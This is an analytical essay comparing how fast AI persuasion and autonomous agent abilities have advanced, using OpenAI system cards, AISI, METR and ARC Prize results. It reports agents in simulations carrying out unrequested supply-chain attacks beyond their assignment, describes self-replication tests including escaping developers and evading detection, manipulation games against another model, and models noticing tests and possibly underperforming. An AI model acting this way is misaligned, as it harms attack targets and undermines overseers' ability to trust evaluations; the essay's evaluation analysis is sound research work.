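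Accidents like these are reported individually, without a record of how many similar runs ended harmlessly. AISI therefore also ran simulations, in which no real system was at risk, and counted how often agents attacked targets outside their assignment. With OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This more than fourfold rise between two models released in the same year could reflect more frequent attempts, a higher success rate per attempt, or both, and only a higher success rate would be growth in autonomous capability.

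## What evaluators found when they tested both abilities

Most of the evidence comes from separate teams testing different models, so it can't show directly which ability was further along at a given time. A few organisations have tested the same models, or models from the same period, for both abilities. In 2024 their results put persuasion slightly ahead. By September 2026 OpenAI had given a model its highest rating for hacking, but it had also stopped rating persuasion.

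Google DeepMind's 2024 paper *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* made an early comparison of the two abilities. It tested the first Gemini models for persuasion and deception, and for self-proliferation, the ability of an agent to copy itself and obtain the money and computing power to keep running. The researchers found no strongly dangerous ability of either kind, but they considered persuasion and deception more mature than self-proliferation.

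### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI rated a longer series of models. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels for each of four risks: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. These are the levels for the last two.

| Level | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | Takes single actions when told to |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, or a conversation with a random person | Chains actions together to acquire resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks in a small test project |
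| High | As persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Does open-ended AI research that is a significant step towards improving itself |
| Critical | Can get almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | Survives and copies itself in the wild, escapes from its developer's computers, or does AI research with no human help |

OpenAI called these thresholds speculative. It could release a model only if the model rated Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could continue developing it only if it rated High or below.

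The same rating can mean very different amounts of ability in the two columns. A model reaches Medium in persuasion by being as persuasive as an ordinary person, but it can reach Medium in autonomy by doing coding that a junior programmer would find easy. The step from Medium to High in persuasion is also enormous. A champion debater is more persuasive than a random person, but very few debaters change a country. The Critical level also requires that people act against their own interests, which is the condition Narayanan and Kapoor put on their prediction.

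The forum post *GPT-4o System Card* calls OpenAI's High thresholds "alarmingly high" and argues that the Medium ones don't matter at all. The second claim goes a little too far. Although a Medium rating did not stop a release, OpenAI responded to such ratings by training o1 to refuse political persuasion tasks and by monitoring for misuse.

### Ratings from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5

OpenAI published its ratings in system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models.

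| Model | System card | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Medium (borderline) | Low |
| o1-preview and o1-mini | September 2024 | Medium | Low |
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Medium | Medium |
| Deep research | February 2025 | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Medium | Low |

On these ratings, persuasion reached Medium between five and six months before autonomy did.

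OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* compares the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on political topics. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of twelve cases, and OpenAI judged that the model's persuasion rating had marginally crossed into Medium.

GPT-4o's voice version stayed at Low. In a study of more than 3,800 people, its recorded clips shifted people's stated party preference 78% as much as clips by humans did, and its conversations shifted it 65% as much as conversations with a human. A week later, OpenAI measured effects of 0.8% for the AI conversations and −0.72% for the clips, both close to zero. These results fit the idea that AI's lead over people would be smaller in speech than in text, but GPT-4o was also older than most of the models that beat the debaters.

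The Low rating for autonomy was much clearer. OpenAI gave GPT-4o tasks an agent would need to complete to copy itself and acquire resources, such as setting up an open-source language model on a cloud server. It failed in all 100 trials. It completed some steps, such as creating login keys, but spent a lot of time on simple mistakes.

Part of persuasion's lead may come from how the tests count partial success. An agent that completes nine of ten steps fails the task, whereas a chatbot that shifts opinion half as much as a human does still has a measurable effect.

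OpenAI's *o1 System Card* of September 2024 gave o1-preview and o1-mini the same ratings for persuasion and autonomy as GPT-4o. OpenAI tested the persuasiveness of the full o1 model on posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Evaluators scored replies by people and by models from 1 to 5 for persuasiveness. The *o1 System Card* of December 2024 placed o1 in the 80th to 90th percentile of humans, meaning that a random reply from o1 had an 80% to 90% chance of scoring higher than a random human reply. OpenAI would have considered a result above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman.

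The evaluators had not written the posts, so this test measured how persuasive an argument looked, not whether it changed anyone's mind. It also did not distinguish between the models, because GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and later o3-mini all scored in the same range.

### Flat persuasion scores and rising agent scores

The system cards also show how much each ability improved over about six months. The hacking exercises in the table are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find secret text in a deliberately vulnerable system. The software problems come from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs and requests from open-source projects.

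| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Later model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum replies, percentile of humans | 80th to 90th | 80th to 90th | 80th to 90th (o3-mini) |
| Software problems solved | 19% | 41% | 61% (o3-mini) |
| Professional-level hacking exercises solved | 1% | 13% | 47% (deep research) |

When OpenAI asked people to choose the more persuasive of two short political messages, they preferred o1's to GPT-4o's 47.1% of the time. OpenAI repeated the test for the o3-mini system card, and o1 won 53.3% of the time. Both results are close to a tie, but over the same months o1 solved more than twice as many software problems as GPT-4o had.

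This is some of the best evidence that agents were improving faster, because one company tested both abilities over a short period, but it has weaknesses. The percentile score has little room to rise above 90. The models got 10 attempts at each hacking exercise at first and 12 later, and OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* notes that using slightly older exercises may have understated the abilities of GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI also kept updating GPT-4o, and the version in the persuasion comparisons was newer than the one that solved 19% of the software problems. The levers study showed that such updates can make a model more persuasive, so the changing baseline may have hidden some progress in persuasion.

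The score that raised o3-mini's autonomy rating to Medium depended heavily on the scaffold. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025) attributes the new rating to the model's performance on SWE-bench Verified, where it solved 61% of the problems with OpenAI's own tools but 39% with the scaffold OpenAI used for its other models. In the same comparison, o1, which OpenAI had rated Low, solved 48%.

Some of o3-mini's gain may be real, since o1 did not support tools for running code or editing files. But the 2023 definition of Medium requires only that a model complete well-specified coding tasks in a small test project. By solving two fifths of real software problems, o1-preview had arguably already met it. If o1-preview should have been rated Medium, persuasion's lead shrinks from more than five months to about one.

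The ratings also don't show how far one model can lead another in one ability while trailing it in the other. OpenAI released deep research, a version of o3 built for long web searches, in the same month as GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a game in which a model tries to trick GPT-4o into saying a code word without GPT-4o noticing. GPT-4.5 won 72% of its games and deep research won 24%. On a set of basic agent tasks, however, GPT-4.5 scored 40% and deep research scored 78%. METR estimated GPT-4.5's 50% time horizon at around 30 minutes.

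Even the result on manipulation depends on what the game rewards. In a second game, the model played a con artist and GPT-4o played someone who had just received $100. GPT-4.5 got a payment 57% of the time, often by asking for only $2 or $3. Deep research was paid less often but took 21% of the available money, more than any other model. The victim in both games was an AI, so neither result shows which model would be better at deceiving people.

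### Why OpenAI stopped rating persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced its framework. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories on this basis: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement.

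OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and planned to deal with it through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

OpenAI didn't explain in its announcement which of the five conditions persuasion failed. The last is the most likely, because changing public opinion takes time, opponents can answer, and most of the effect fades within a year. Fraud fits this explanation less well, because victims may never get their money back. Persuasion might also have failed the "net new" condition, since propaganda and confidence tricks are much older than AI. But hacking also existed before AI, and OpenAI kept it as a category. It is harder to argue that persuasion failed for not being measurable, because OpenAI had been measuring it in system cards for months, although nobody had a good test for the High or Critical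 levels.

OpenAI also split up the autonomy category. It kept AI self-improvement as a tracked category but moved long-range autonomy and self-replication to a list of research categories, for risks that could be severe but did not yet meet the five conditions. It abolished the Low and Medium levels too. After these changes, readers could no longer use the system cards to compare the two abilities, just after autonomy had begun to catch up.

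Critics immediately noticed that the update dropped persuasion. Fortune (2025) quotes Shyam Krishna, an AI policy researcher, as saying that OpenAI "appears to be shifting its approach". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was happy with the update overall but objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to both changes. He was "definitely not okay with" dropping persuasion and argued that autonomy was advancing too fast to be left in a research category. In his view, a developer that defends only against dangers it can describe in detail will miss the others. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports him on autonomy, but no comparable incident tests his view of persuasion. A developer also has limited staff and must choose which risks to measure most carefully, so a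 list of conditions is reasonable even if OpenAI applied its own inconsistently.

### What the UK government found

AISI has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers both abilities. In late 2023, the best models completed under 5% of the software tasks that take a person at least an hour, and by mid-2025 they completed over 40%.

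AISI also tested self-replication with 11 of the 20 tasks in RepliBench, its own set of tests. The tasks include passing a bank's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time.

A model's chance of copying itself can be much lower than its 60% score on separate tasks, because it must complete every stage of the process. AISI divides the process into four stages: obtaining the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining computing power, copying itself onto the new machines and staying there. If a model had an independent 60% chance of completing each stage, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). AISI found that models were better at the early stages than the later ones. It considered them unlikely to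 succeed in real conditions, where they would also have to avoid detection, and it had seen no model try to replicate itself spontaneously.

For persuasion, AISI relied on the levers study, which some of its own researchers helped run. AISI plots that study's results against the computing power used in training, but plots software and replication skills against time. The persuasion graph therefore can't show how much more persuasive the best model of 2025 was than the best model of 2023. AISI's results show that both abilities were rising, but they show how fast only for autonomy.

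AISI also looked at whether ordinary use of chatbots misleads people, which is closer to measuring harm. In a survey of nearly 2,500 British voters, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used one to research election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In an experiment, people who researched political issues with a chatbot improved their knowledge almost exactly as much as people who searched the internet. AISI concluded that AI's growing persuasive ability had not yet increased belief in misinformation. These findings are reassuring about assistants that answer questions honestly, but we can't infer from them what would happen if a company instructed its assistant to persuade.

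### Whether the order changed or the thresholds did

Google added its threshold for harmful manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. That threshold requires substantial influence in high-stakes settings, which is far above the level GPT-4o had crossed.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for hacking. Its 2023 framework defined that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in all software projects without human help. A model could also qualify by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Since April 2025, OpenAI has defined Critical more broadly, as an ability that could create "unprecedented new pathways to severe harm". OpenAI requires safeguards for models at this level even during development.

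Hacking was the last of OpenAI's four original categories to reach Medium, when the company released deep research in February 2025, and it reached Critical 19 months later. That is strong evidence of fast progress, even allowing for the change in definition. It is less direct evidence about autonomous capability in general, because a model can excel at breaking into computers and still fail at a long project that requires judgement, such as designing useful research.

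OpenAI has no persuasion rating from 2026 to compare with this. When it kept o1 and o3-mini below High, it noted that neither outperformed top human writers. The 2026 experiments with champion debaters suggest that this reason no longer holds, at least for text conversations. But beating a debater by four or five points does not make a model a country-wide change agent, so it's unclear whether today's models would be rated Medium or High on the old scale.

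The highest thresholds are also much easier to test for hacking than for persuasion. A successful attack on a simulated network demonstrates most of the ability needed to attack a real one, but a comparable test of persuasion would be unethical. So even if the two abilities had advanced equally, developers would probably have announced a dangerous level of hacking ability first.

The thresholds explain much of the apparent reversal, but probably not all of it. Persuasion came first in 2024 partly because OpenAI's Medium level required only ordinary human skill, which language models acquire early by imitating human text. Scores that don't depend on a threshold suggest that agents were already improving faster. OpenAI could measure how far persuasion has moved since then by giving GPT-6 Astra the same persuasion tests it gave GPT-4o and o1, with human listeners and the old versions of GPT-4o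 as a fixed baseline.

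## How far tests understate each ability

A model can often do more than a test shows because the test did not use the best prompts, tools or settings. This difference is called the elicitation gap. Comparing test results for persuasion and autonomous capability is only fair if their elicitation gaps are about the same size. In the invented example below, each ability becomes dangerous at a level of 100.

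| Ability | Test result | Share of the ability that the test brought out | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 60 | 90% | 67 |
| Autonomous capability | 50 | 60% | 83 |

Autonomous capability is closer to danger than persuasion, although the test results show the reverse. If both tests had brought out 75% of each ability, the actual levels would have been 80 for persuasion and 67 for autonomous capability, and the test results would have shown the right order. When the gap between tested and actual ability widens over time, the tests also understate growth.

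### Scaffolds and settings

AISI compared the strongest models in a basic scaffold with the best agents built by outside developers, using the coding benchmark SWE-bench. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the best scaffolds gave "an almost 40% increase in average success rate". AISI does not specify whether this means per cent or percentage points. A model that solved 40% of the problems in the basic scaffold would solve about 56% in the best scaffold on the first reading, and about 80% on the second. Per cent fits other results from the time better, since o1 solved 41% with OpenAI's usual scaffold and another 40 points would have taken it above 80%. But models may have scored much lower in AISI's basic scaffold than in OpenAI's, so AISI could still mean percentage points.

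For most of the period AISI studied, a new model in the basic scaffold could not match the previous generation's best agent. That gap has since begun to narrow. This may be because newer models need less help, but AISI notes that the benchmark may have become too easy or that scaffold developers may not have caught up with the latest models. Two weeks of work on a scaffold raised a model's score on AISI's practice hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points.

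A more recent example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's best score as 62.7% in the standard set-up, where it carried forward only the notes it chose to write. Its best score was 99.9% in a set-up where it also kept its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations instead of losing the early parts. The higher score cost about $19,000 to produce, compared with $26,000 for the lower one. At low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5% in the standard set-up and 98.0% in the other.

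ARC Prize keeps the standard set-up because it gives every company's model the same conditions. The higher score is a better guide to danger, since anyone trying to get the most out of a model would use the features its developer built for it. OpenAI had already complained that the standard set-up understated an earlier model's ability. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support its complaint.

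### Token budgets

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens (words or parts of words) an agent may read and write on a task. AISI allows 2.5 million per task when it measures time horizons for hacking. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this limit makes the results understate what models can do. But without it, recent models pass so many tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

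AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit to 50 million increased the leading models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. That sevenfold increase is 2.8 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at four months per doubling. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite takes people about 12 hours.

A fixed token limit affects long tasks most, since they require more tokens. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long one. No model completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so a fixed limit understates their progress. For models released over the past year, AISI's growth trend was about 60% steeper with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which would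 shorten a four-month doubling time to two and a half months.

Larger budgets do not help with every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised the budgets on five benchmarks that don't test hacking and averaged the gains across six models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
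| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Coding | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks already had large token budgets, which helps explain their small gains. HealthBench gained almost nothing even though its original budget was tiny. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code. A model can't test medical advice before giving it, and a persuader can't test an argument on a listener before using it, so extra tokens would probably improve persuasion less than hacking.

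Extra attempts did help on HealthBench, where the success rate rose by 14 points when McFadyen and colleagues let models submit several answers and counted the best one. The models could evidently write better answers than their first ones, but someone had to pick them out. The levers study used a reward model to do this for persuasion.

Even where larger budgets help, the gains eventually slow. The agents in *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but eventually each tenfold increase added less than the last. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), larger budgets helped agents attack systems but not investigate past attacks. Agents that missed a key clue in an investigation often just made more searches. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also finds that performance levels off, though the largest useful budget has grown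 over time.

The cost of a large token budget would not stop many attackers. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* quotes AISI's estimate that a 100-million-token attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But neither model completed the attack.

Some features of these tests make agents look more capable than they would be in practice. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and agents start with access to them. In the hacking exercises, agents receive an automatic signal when they succeed. Agents in OpenAI's everyday research also had much shorter horizons than METR's tests suggest.

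### What persuasion experiments leave out

In the levers study, Hackenburg and colleagues could not fine-tune most of the leading commercial models, so they only selected among the replies those models wrote. In the expert study, they relied on prompts. A company could train its best model on millions of its own conversations, and nobody has published a test of such a model. It is hard to guess how much more persuasive that training would make it, because persuasion training increased a small open model's effect by up to half, whereas selecting replies added little to the effect of commercial models. Outsiders also have less training data. AISI does not release most of the transcripts from the expert study, partly because people could use them to train persuasive models.

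The choice of prompt may also have led the expert study to understate how persuasive GPT-5.4 is. Every model in the study's opinion experiments received the information prompt, which had nearly halved GPT-5's effect in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, and GPT-5.4 may respond to it in the same way.

The conversations were also short, written exchanges with strangers. Within each experiment, every conversation was about a new issue, so no model could return to an argument that had almost worked. A personal assistant with memory could return to such an argument and wait until the user was more receptive. Voice and video might make models more or less persuasive.

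Unlike an experimenter, a campaign can choose its targets. The average effect in the levers study was 9.4 points overall and 15.2 among people who initially disagreed with the statement, partly because their opinions had further to shift. A campaign could increase its average effect by asking people their opinion first and targeting those who disagree.

Better predictions would help more. Suppose the true effect of a conversation averages 10 points and varies between people with a standard deviation of 10. If a campaign's predictions have a correlation of 0.3 with the true effects, and it talks only to the most promising tenth of people, it gains

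1.75 × 0.3 × 10 ≈ 5.3 points

The top tenth of a bell curve averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. A campaign aimed only at the tenth of people predicted to be easiest to persuade would therefore move them by about 15 points without a more persuasive model, or by 27.5 points if the predictions were perfect. It would reach fewer people, which matters less to a fraudster than to a political party.

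Ethics rules limit tests of deception, so experimenters have tried only mild forms. In the levers study, telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. Chen and colleagues had one chatbot claim to be human and another admit to being an AI, and found no difference in their effects immediately or five weeks later. Such lies seem to add little when the aim is to change opinions on policy. We can learn much less from these results about fraud, where a model might imitate a victim's daughter or invent an emergency.

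### Paid listeners

Other features of persuasion experiments probably exaggerate what AI could achieve outside them. Participants in the expert study earned about £12 an hour and had to pass an attention check. People in the levers study did engage by choice to some extent, staying for seven exchanges on average when they could have left after two. But outside a survey, fewer than 1% of the people who saw Chen and colleagues' advert talked to the chatbot. Nobody in these experiments argued the other side afterwards, as an opposing campaign would.

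These features limit how much a campaign would gain from the model's ability, but they don't reduce the ability itself. A test can therefore understate what a model could do in conversation and still overstate the harm to the public.

Ratings of how persuasive a message seems, which OpenAI used for o1, could overstate or understate a model's ability to persuade. Chen and colleagues point out that these ratings rarely match how much messages change people's minds.

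### The cost of trying again

Evaluators can look for better ways to run an agent by changing a setting and repeating the test, often within days. They time people on the tasks once and reuse those times for every new model, whereas a persuasion test needs new listeners each time.

With the earlier assumptions about how much people vary, detecting a one-point difference between two set-ups takes about 12,500 conversations and costs $42,000. Comparing ten new set-ups with a baseline at the same precision takes 6,270 conversations for each of the 11, or about 69,000 in total, which is almost as many as the whole levers study had participants.

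Large differences take far fewer people to detect, because the required number falls with the square of the difference. A nine-point improvement would show up with about 80 people per set-up. A single run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000, and a persuasion team could screen many prompts and training methods for big gains at that price, so money isn't the main obstacle. But the team could not speed up a test of whether six months with an assistant changes someone's politics.

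Persuasion results also take longer to appear. Hackenburg and colleagues ran the expert study from 16 October 2025 to 13 May 2026 and published it in June, eight months after the first conversation. GPT-5.4, one of the newest models they tested, came out in March. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, and Buntz (2026) reported both of its ARC-AGI-3 scores that day in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The November revision of the expert study added a follow-up of the original participants but no newer models.

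Any comparison of the two abilities that September therefore set a new agent against persuaders at least six months old. At four months per doubling, time horizons grow about 2.8-fold in six months. If persuasion grew at the 1.1 to 1.5 points a year estimated earlier, it would gain less than a point in that time, and the delay would hardly matter. But the delay could also hide a larger jump, like the 3.5 points that one update to GPT-4o added in under eight months.

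### Models that notice a test

A model that recognises a test may hide an ability or refuse a request it would otherwise follow. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its tests and found no model reasoning about deliberately doing badly, although a few noticed the test and acted differently. The search relied on what the models wrote, so it could have missed underperformance they didn't mention. Recognising a test could affect results for either ability, and there is no good evidence that it affects one more than the other.

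### Which gap is probably larger

Tests probably understate AI persuasion only modestly for a single text conversation with a stranger. The AI in the expert study already wrote almost as much as people could read, and personal information has added little. Tests seem to understate agents' abilities more, since a bigger token budget alone multiplied one time horizon by seven. But evaluators know this, and they increasingly publish results with larger budgets and better scaffolds.

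The gap could be much larger for a model that a company had trained to persuade and that people used every day for months. No published experiment comes close to those conditions. The gap between the best published result and what is already possible is therefore slightly more likely than not to be larger for persuasion than for agents. The estimate is uncertain because the untested methods might add little, as personalization did, and because agents were still improving at the largest budgets in some of AISI's tests. If persuasion does have the larger gap, agents' apparent lead is partly due to better testing.

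## Whether the two trends can be put on one scale

Even perfect tests would measure persuasion in percentage points and autonomous capability in hours. If a child grows six centimetres and learns a thousand words in a year, we can't say whether she grew faster than she learned. To compare the two AI trends, we first have to put them in the same unit, and the choice of unit can decide which one is faster.

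### One record, three shapes

The table shows METR's estimates for four models in three ways. The last column is an estimate of how often each model would complete a task that takes a person an hour, based on the logistic curve from METR's method with a slope of 0.6 for every model.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 0 | 8% |
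| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 4.1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 5.9 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 7.7 | 90% |

The last three models came out six months apart. Progress sped up when measured in hours (a gain of 2.6, then 8.4), held steady in doublings (1.8 each time), and slowed in success rates (a gain of 25 points, then 15). The forum post *How to game the METR plot* argues that the time horizon may add little information beyond a model's accuracy. METR does calculate the horizon from success rates, so none of these measures shows the true shape of progress.

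METR has a good reason to use a logarithmic scale, since it found that exponential growth fitted its results up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a curve that reaches infinity on a fixed date. METR also notes that nobody can estimate a ceiling before growth slows, because small differences in the data would move the estimate enormously. A straight line on a logarithmic chart makes forecasting easier, but it does not show that every doubling adds the same amount of ability or danger. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work an AI can take over.

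A task's size could reasonably be measured by its price instead of by how long it takes a human. But OpenAI found that price did not predict whether a model would succeed on a set of paid freelance programming jobs, so those jobs would have no meaningful horizon in dollars.

Persuasion can also look exponential. In the levers study, a tenfold increase in training compute added about 1.59 points, so we could describe a persuader by the compute a typical model would need to match it. Growth of 1.1 points a year then becomes fivefold annual growth, which is faster than the 3.6-fold annual growth in time horizons since 2019. The 3.5-point gain from the update to GPT-4o becomes a 160-fold increase. The fivefold rate is circular, because the 1.1 points came from assuming that compute grows fivefold a year. But someone who saw only the two exponential charts would conclude that persuasion was growing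 faster.

The points scale has a ceiling, and results depend on the listeners and the subject. In a 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI's lead over human persuaders ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten policy issues. It was 8.7 points for listeners at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 for those at the 75th, partly because people who already agreed had less room to move.

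The choice of audience can also change the growth rate. If a new audience responds half as strongly to every model, the annual gain in points halves. The doubling time for horizons, by contrast, stays the same if every horizon doubles.

### A six-point lead in other units

In the first experiment, champion debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by about 6.0 points more than the debaters did. The table shows that lead in other units. Its last row comes from the second experiment, in which AI had to write at human speed and length against coached debaters.

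| Unit | AI's lead |
|---|---|
| Points on the opinion scale | 6.0 |
| Ratio of AI's effect to the debaters' | (8.3 + 6.0) / 8.3 ≈ 1.7 |
| Standard deviations between persuaders | 6.0 / 0.7 ≈ 8.6 |
| Points, with AI at human speed and length | 0.0 |

The first three rows describe the same result, but "1.7 times as persuasive" sounds modest and "8.6 standard deviations" sounds superhuman. If skill followed a bell curve, nobody who has ever lived would be that far above the average. The number is large because skilled persuaders differ so little that even a small lead equals many standard deviations.

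The 0.7 is a spread pooled across several groups of human persuaders, not one estimated directly from debaters. Hackenburg and colleagues substituted it because the model fitted to the debaters' own results put the spread between them at zero, which would make AI's lead infinite.

AISI uses something like the ratio for scientific knowledge, reporting that models went from 40% below biology experts in 2022 to 60% above them in 2025. AI's lead of about 70% over debaters would look similar on that scale. METR's tasks do not allow the same comparison, because METR times only the people who finish a task, and a model can at most finish it too.

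Whether a lead grew or shrank can depend on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. In the ten-month follow-up, AI's lead over all the human persuaders shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5, but the ratio of AI's effect to theirs grew from 1.8 to nearly 5. The later ratio is very unreliable, since the true human effect may be zero.

Time horizons can produce equally strange numbers. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, another forum post, proposes a horizon based on the longest task at which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. The post finds it by calculating where the two logistic curves cross:

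log₂ H = (a_AI − a_human) / (b_AI − b_human)

Here H is the new horizon in minutes, a is the log odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is how much those log odds fall each time task length doubles. On this measure horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the usual 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

For Claude Opus 4.5, b is about 0.40, and for people it is 0.38. Dividing by the difference gives a horizon of 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, whereas METR's own estimate at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes. The result also depends heavily on the human data. METR's curve for people implies that they succeed at 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-motivated people succeeded at half of them, the horizon would fall to 36 minutes. The post warns against taking the 444 billion literally, and the debaters' infinite deficit deserves the same caution because it also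 comes from dividing by a number close to zero.

### How the choice of tasks moves the horizon

METR reports that time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes.

Horizons also differ between sets of similar technical tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* uses 17 unusual machine-learning problems and puts Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three to four times METR's figure. Its author could not afford to time people, so he asked four language models to estimate how long each problem would take a human researcher. He also estimated three of the problems himself, and his estimates were three to eight times shorter than the models'. Adjusting the models' estimates to match his brings the horizons close to METR's, though he thinks this is probably a coincidence.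 The adjustment changes the doubling time much less, from 4.8 months to 5.7.

METR's own estimate for Opus 4.6 is also sensitive to which tasks are included and to how the model does on short ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that excluding public tasks cuts the horizon from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of a few research-engineering problems. The estimate can also fall when the model passes more tasks. If Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the fitted curve would have been steeper, and the estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9.

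Errors like these matter less for dates than for levels. METR's post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* calculates that a tenfold error in every horizon would move an arrival date by only about two years. With a four-month doubling time, a fourfold error would move it by eight months. Errors matter more for persuasion because it grows slowly, at 1.1 to 1.5 points a year. A 4-point error moves the date by about three years, and choosing different issues could easily cause one that large.

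### Four candidate scales

A common scale has to replace points and hours with a measure that applies to both abilities. The table compares four candidates and gives two versions of the first, because the order depends on which programmers are the baseline.

| Scale | Main assumption | Persuasion | Autonomous capability | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a human baseline (contractors new to the software) | The debaters and the programmers are equally demanding baselines | Champion debaters, by autumn 2025 | Mid-2025 | Autonomy |
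| Passing a human baseline (staff who maintain the software) | As above | Champion debaters, by autumn 2025 | Between February and September 2026 | Persuasion |
| Position in the human distribution | A standard deviation is worth the same for both | 8.6 above the average debater, autumn 2025 | 1.4 above METR's participants, November 2025 | Persuasion |
| Cost of matching a human | The two jobs are comparable | Pennies instead of £7 per conversation, autumn 2025 | Cheaper on research budgets up to $3,300, 2026 | Persuasion |
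| Reaching a harm-based threshold | The thresholds represent equal harm | No date | Hacking, September 2026 | Autonomy |

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* gives a 50% horizon of 98 minutes for the people METR tested. According to the older estimates in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), Grok 4 passed that in July 2025 with 109 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 138 in August. METR thinks its participants had too little incentive to finish long tasks, so the human figure is probably too low.

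The staff who maintained METR's software repaired it 5 to 18 times as fast as contractors. If their time horizons are also 5 to 18 times as long as the contractors', they would be between 8 and 29 hours. Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours in February 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, with a reported horizon of about 40 hours, passed 29 hours in September.

The persuasion date is the latest possible one, because Hackenburg and colleagues began their experiments in October 2025 and an older model might also have beaten the debaters. The date for less skilled people is certainly earlier, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, beat paid members of the public in the quiz experiment.

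**Human distribution.** METR estimates that the time people need for a task varies by a factor of about 2.2 per standard deviation (0.78 on the natural logarithm). METR first estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes, about three times the human figure of 98 minutes, which puts the model ln(2.95) / 0.78 ≈ 1.4 standard deviations ahead. This understates the model's lead, because METR's spread includes luck between attempts as well as differences between people.

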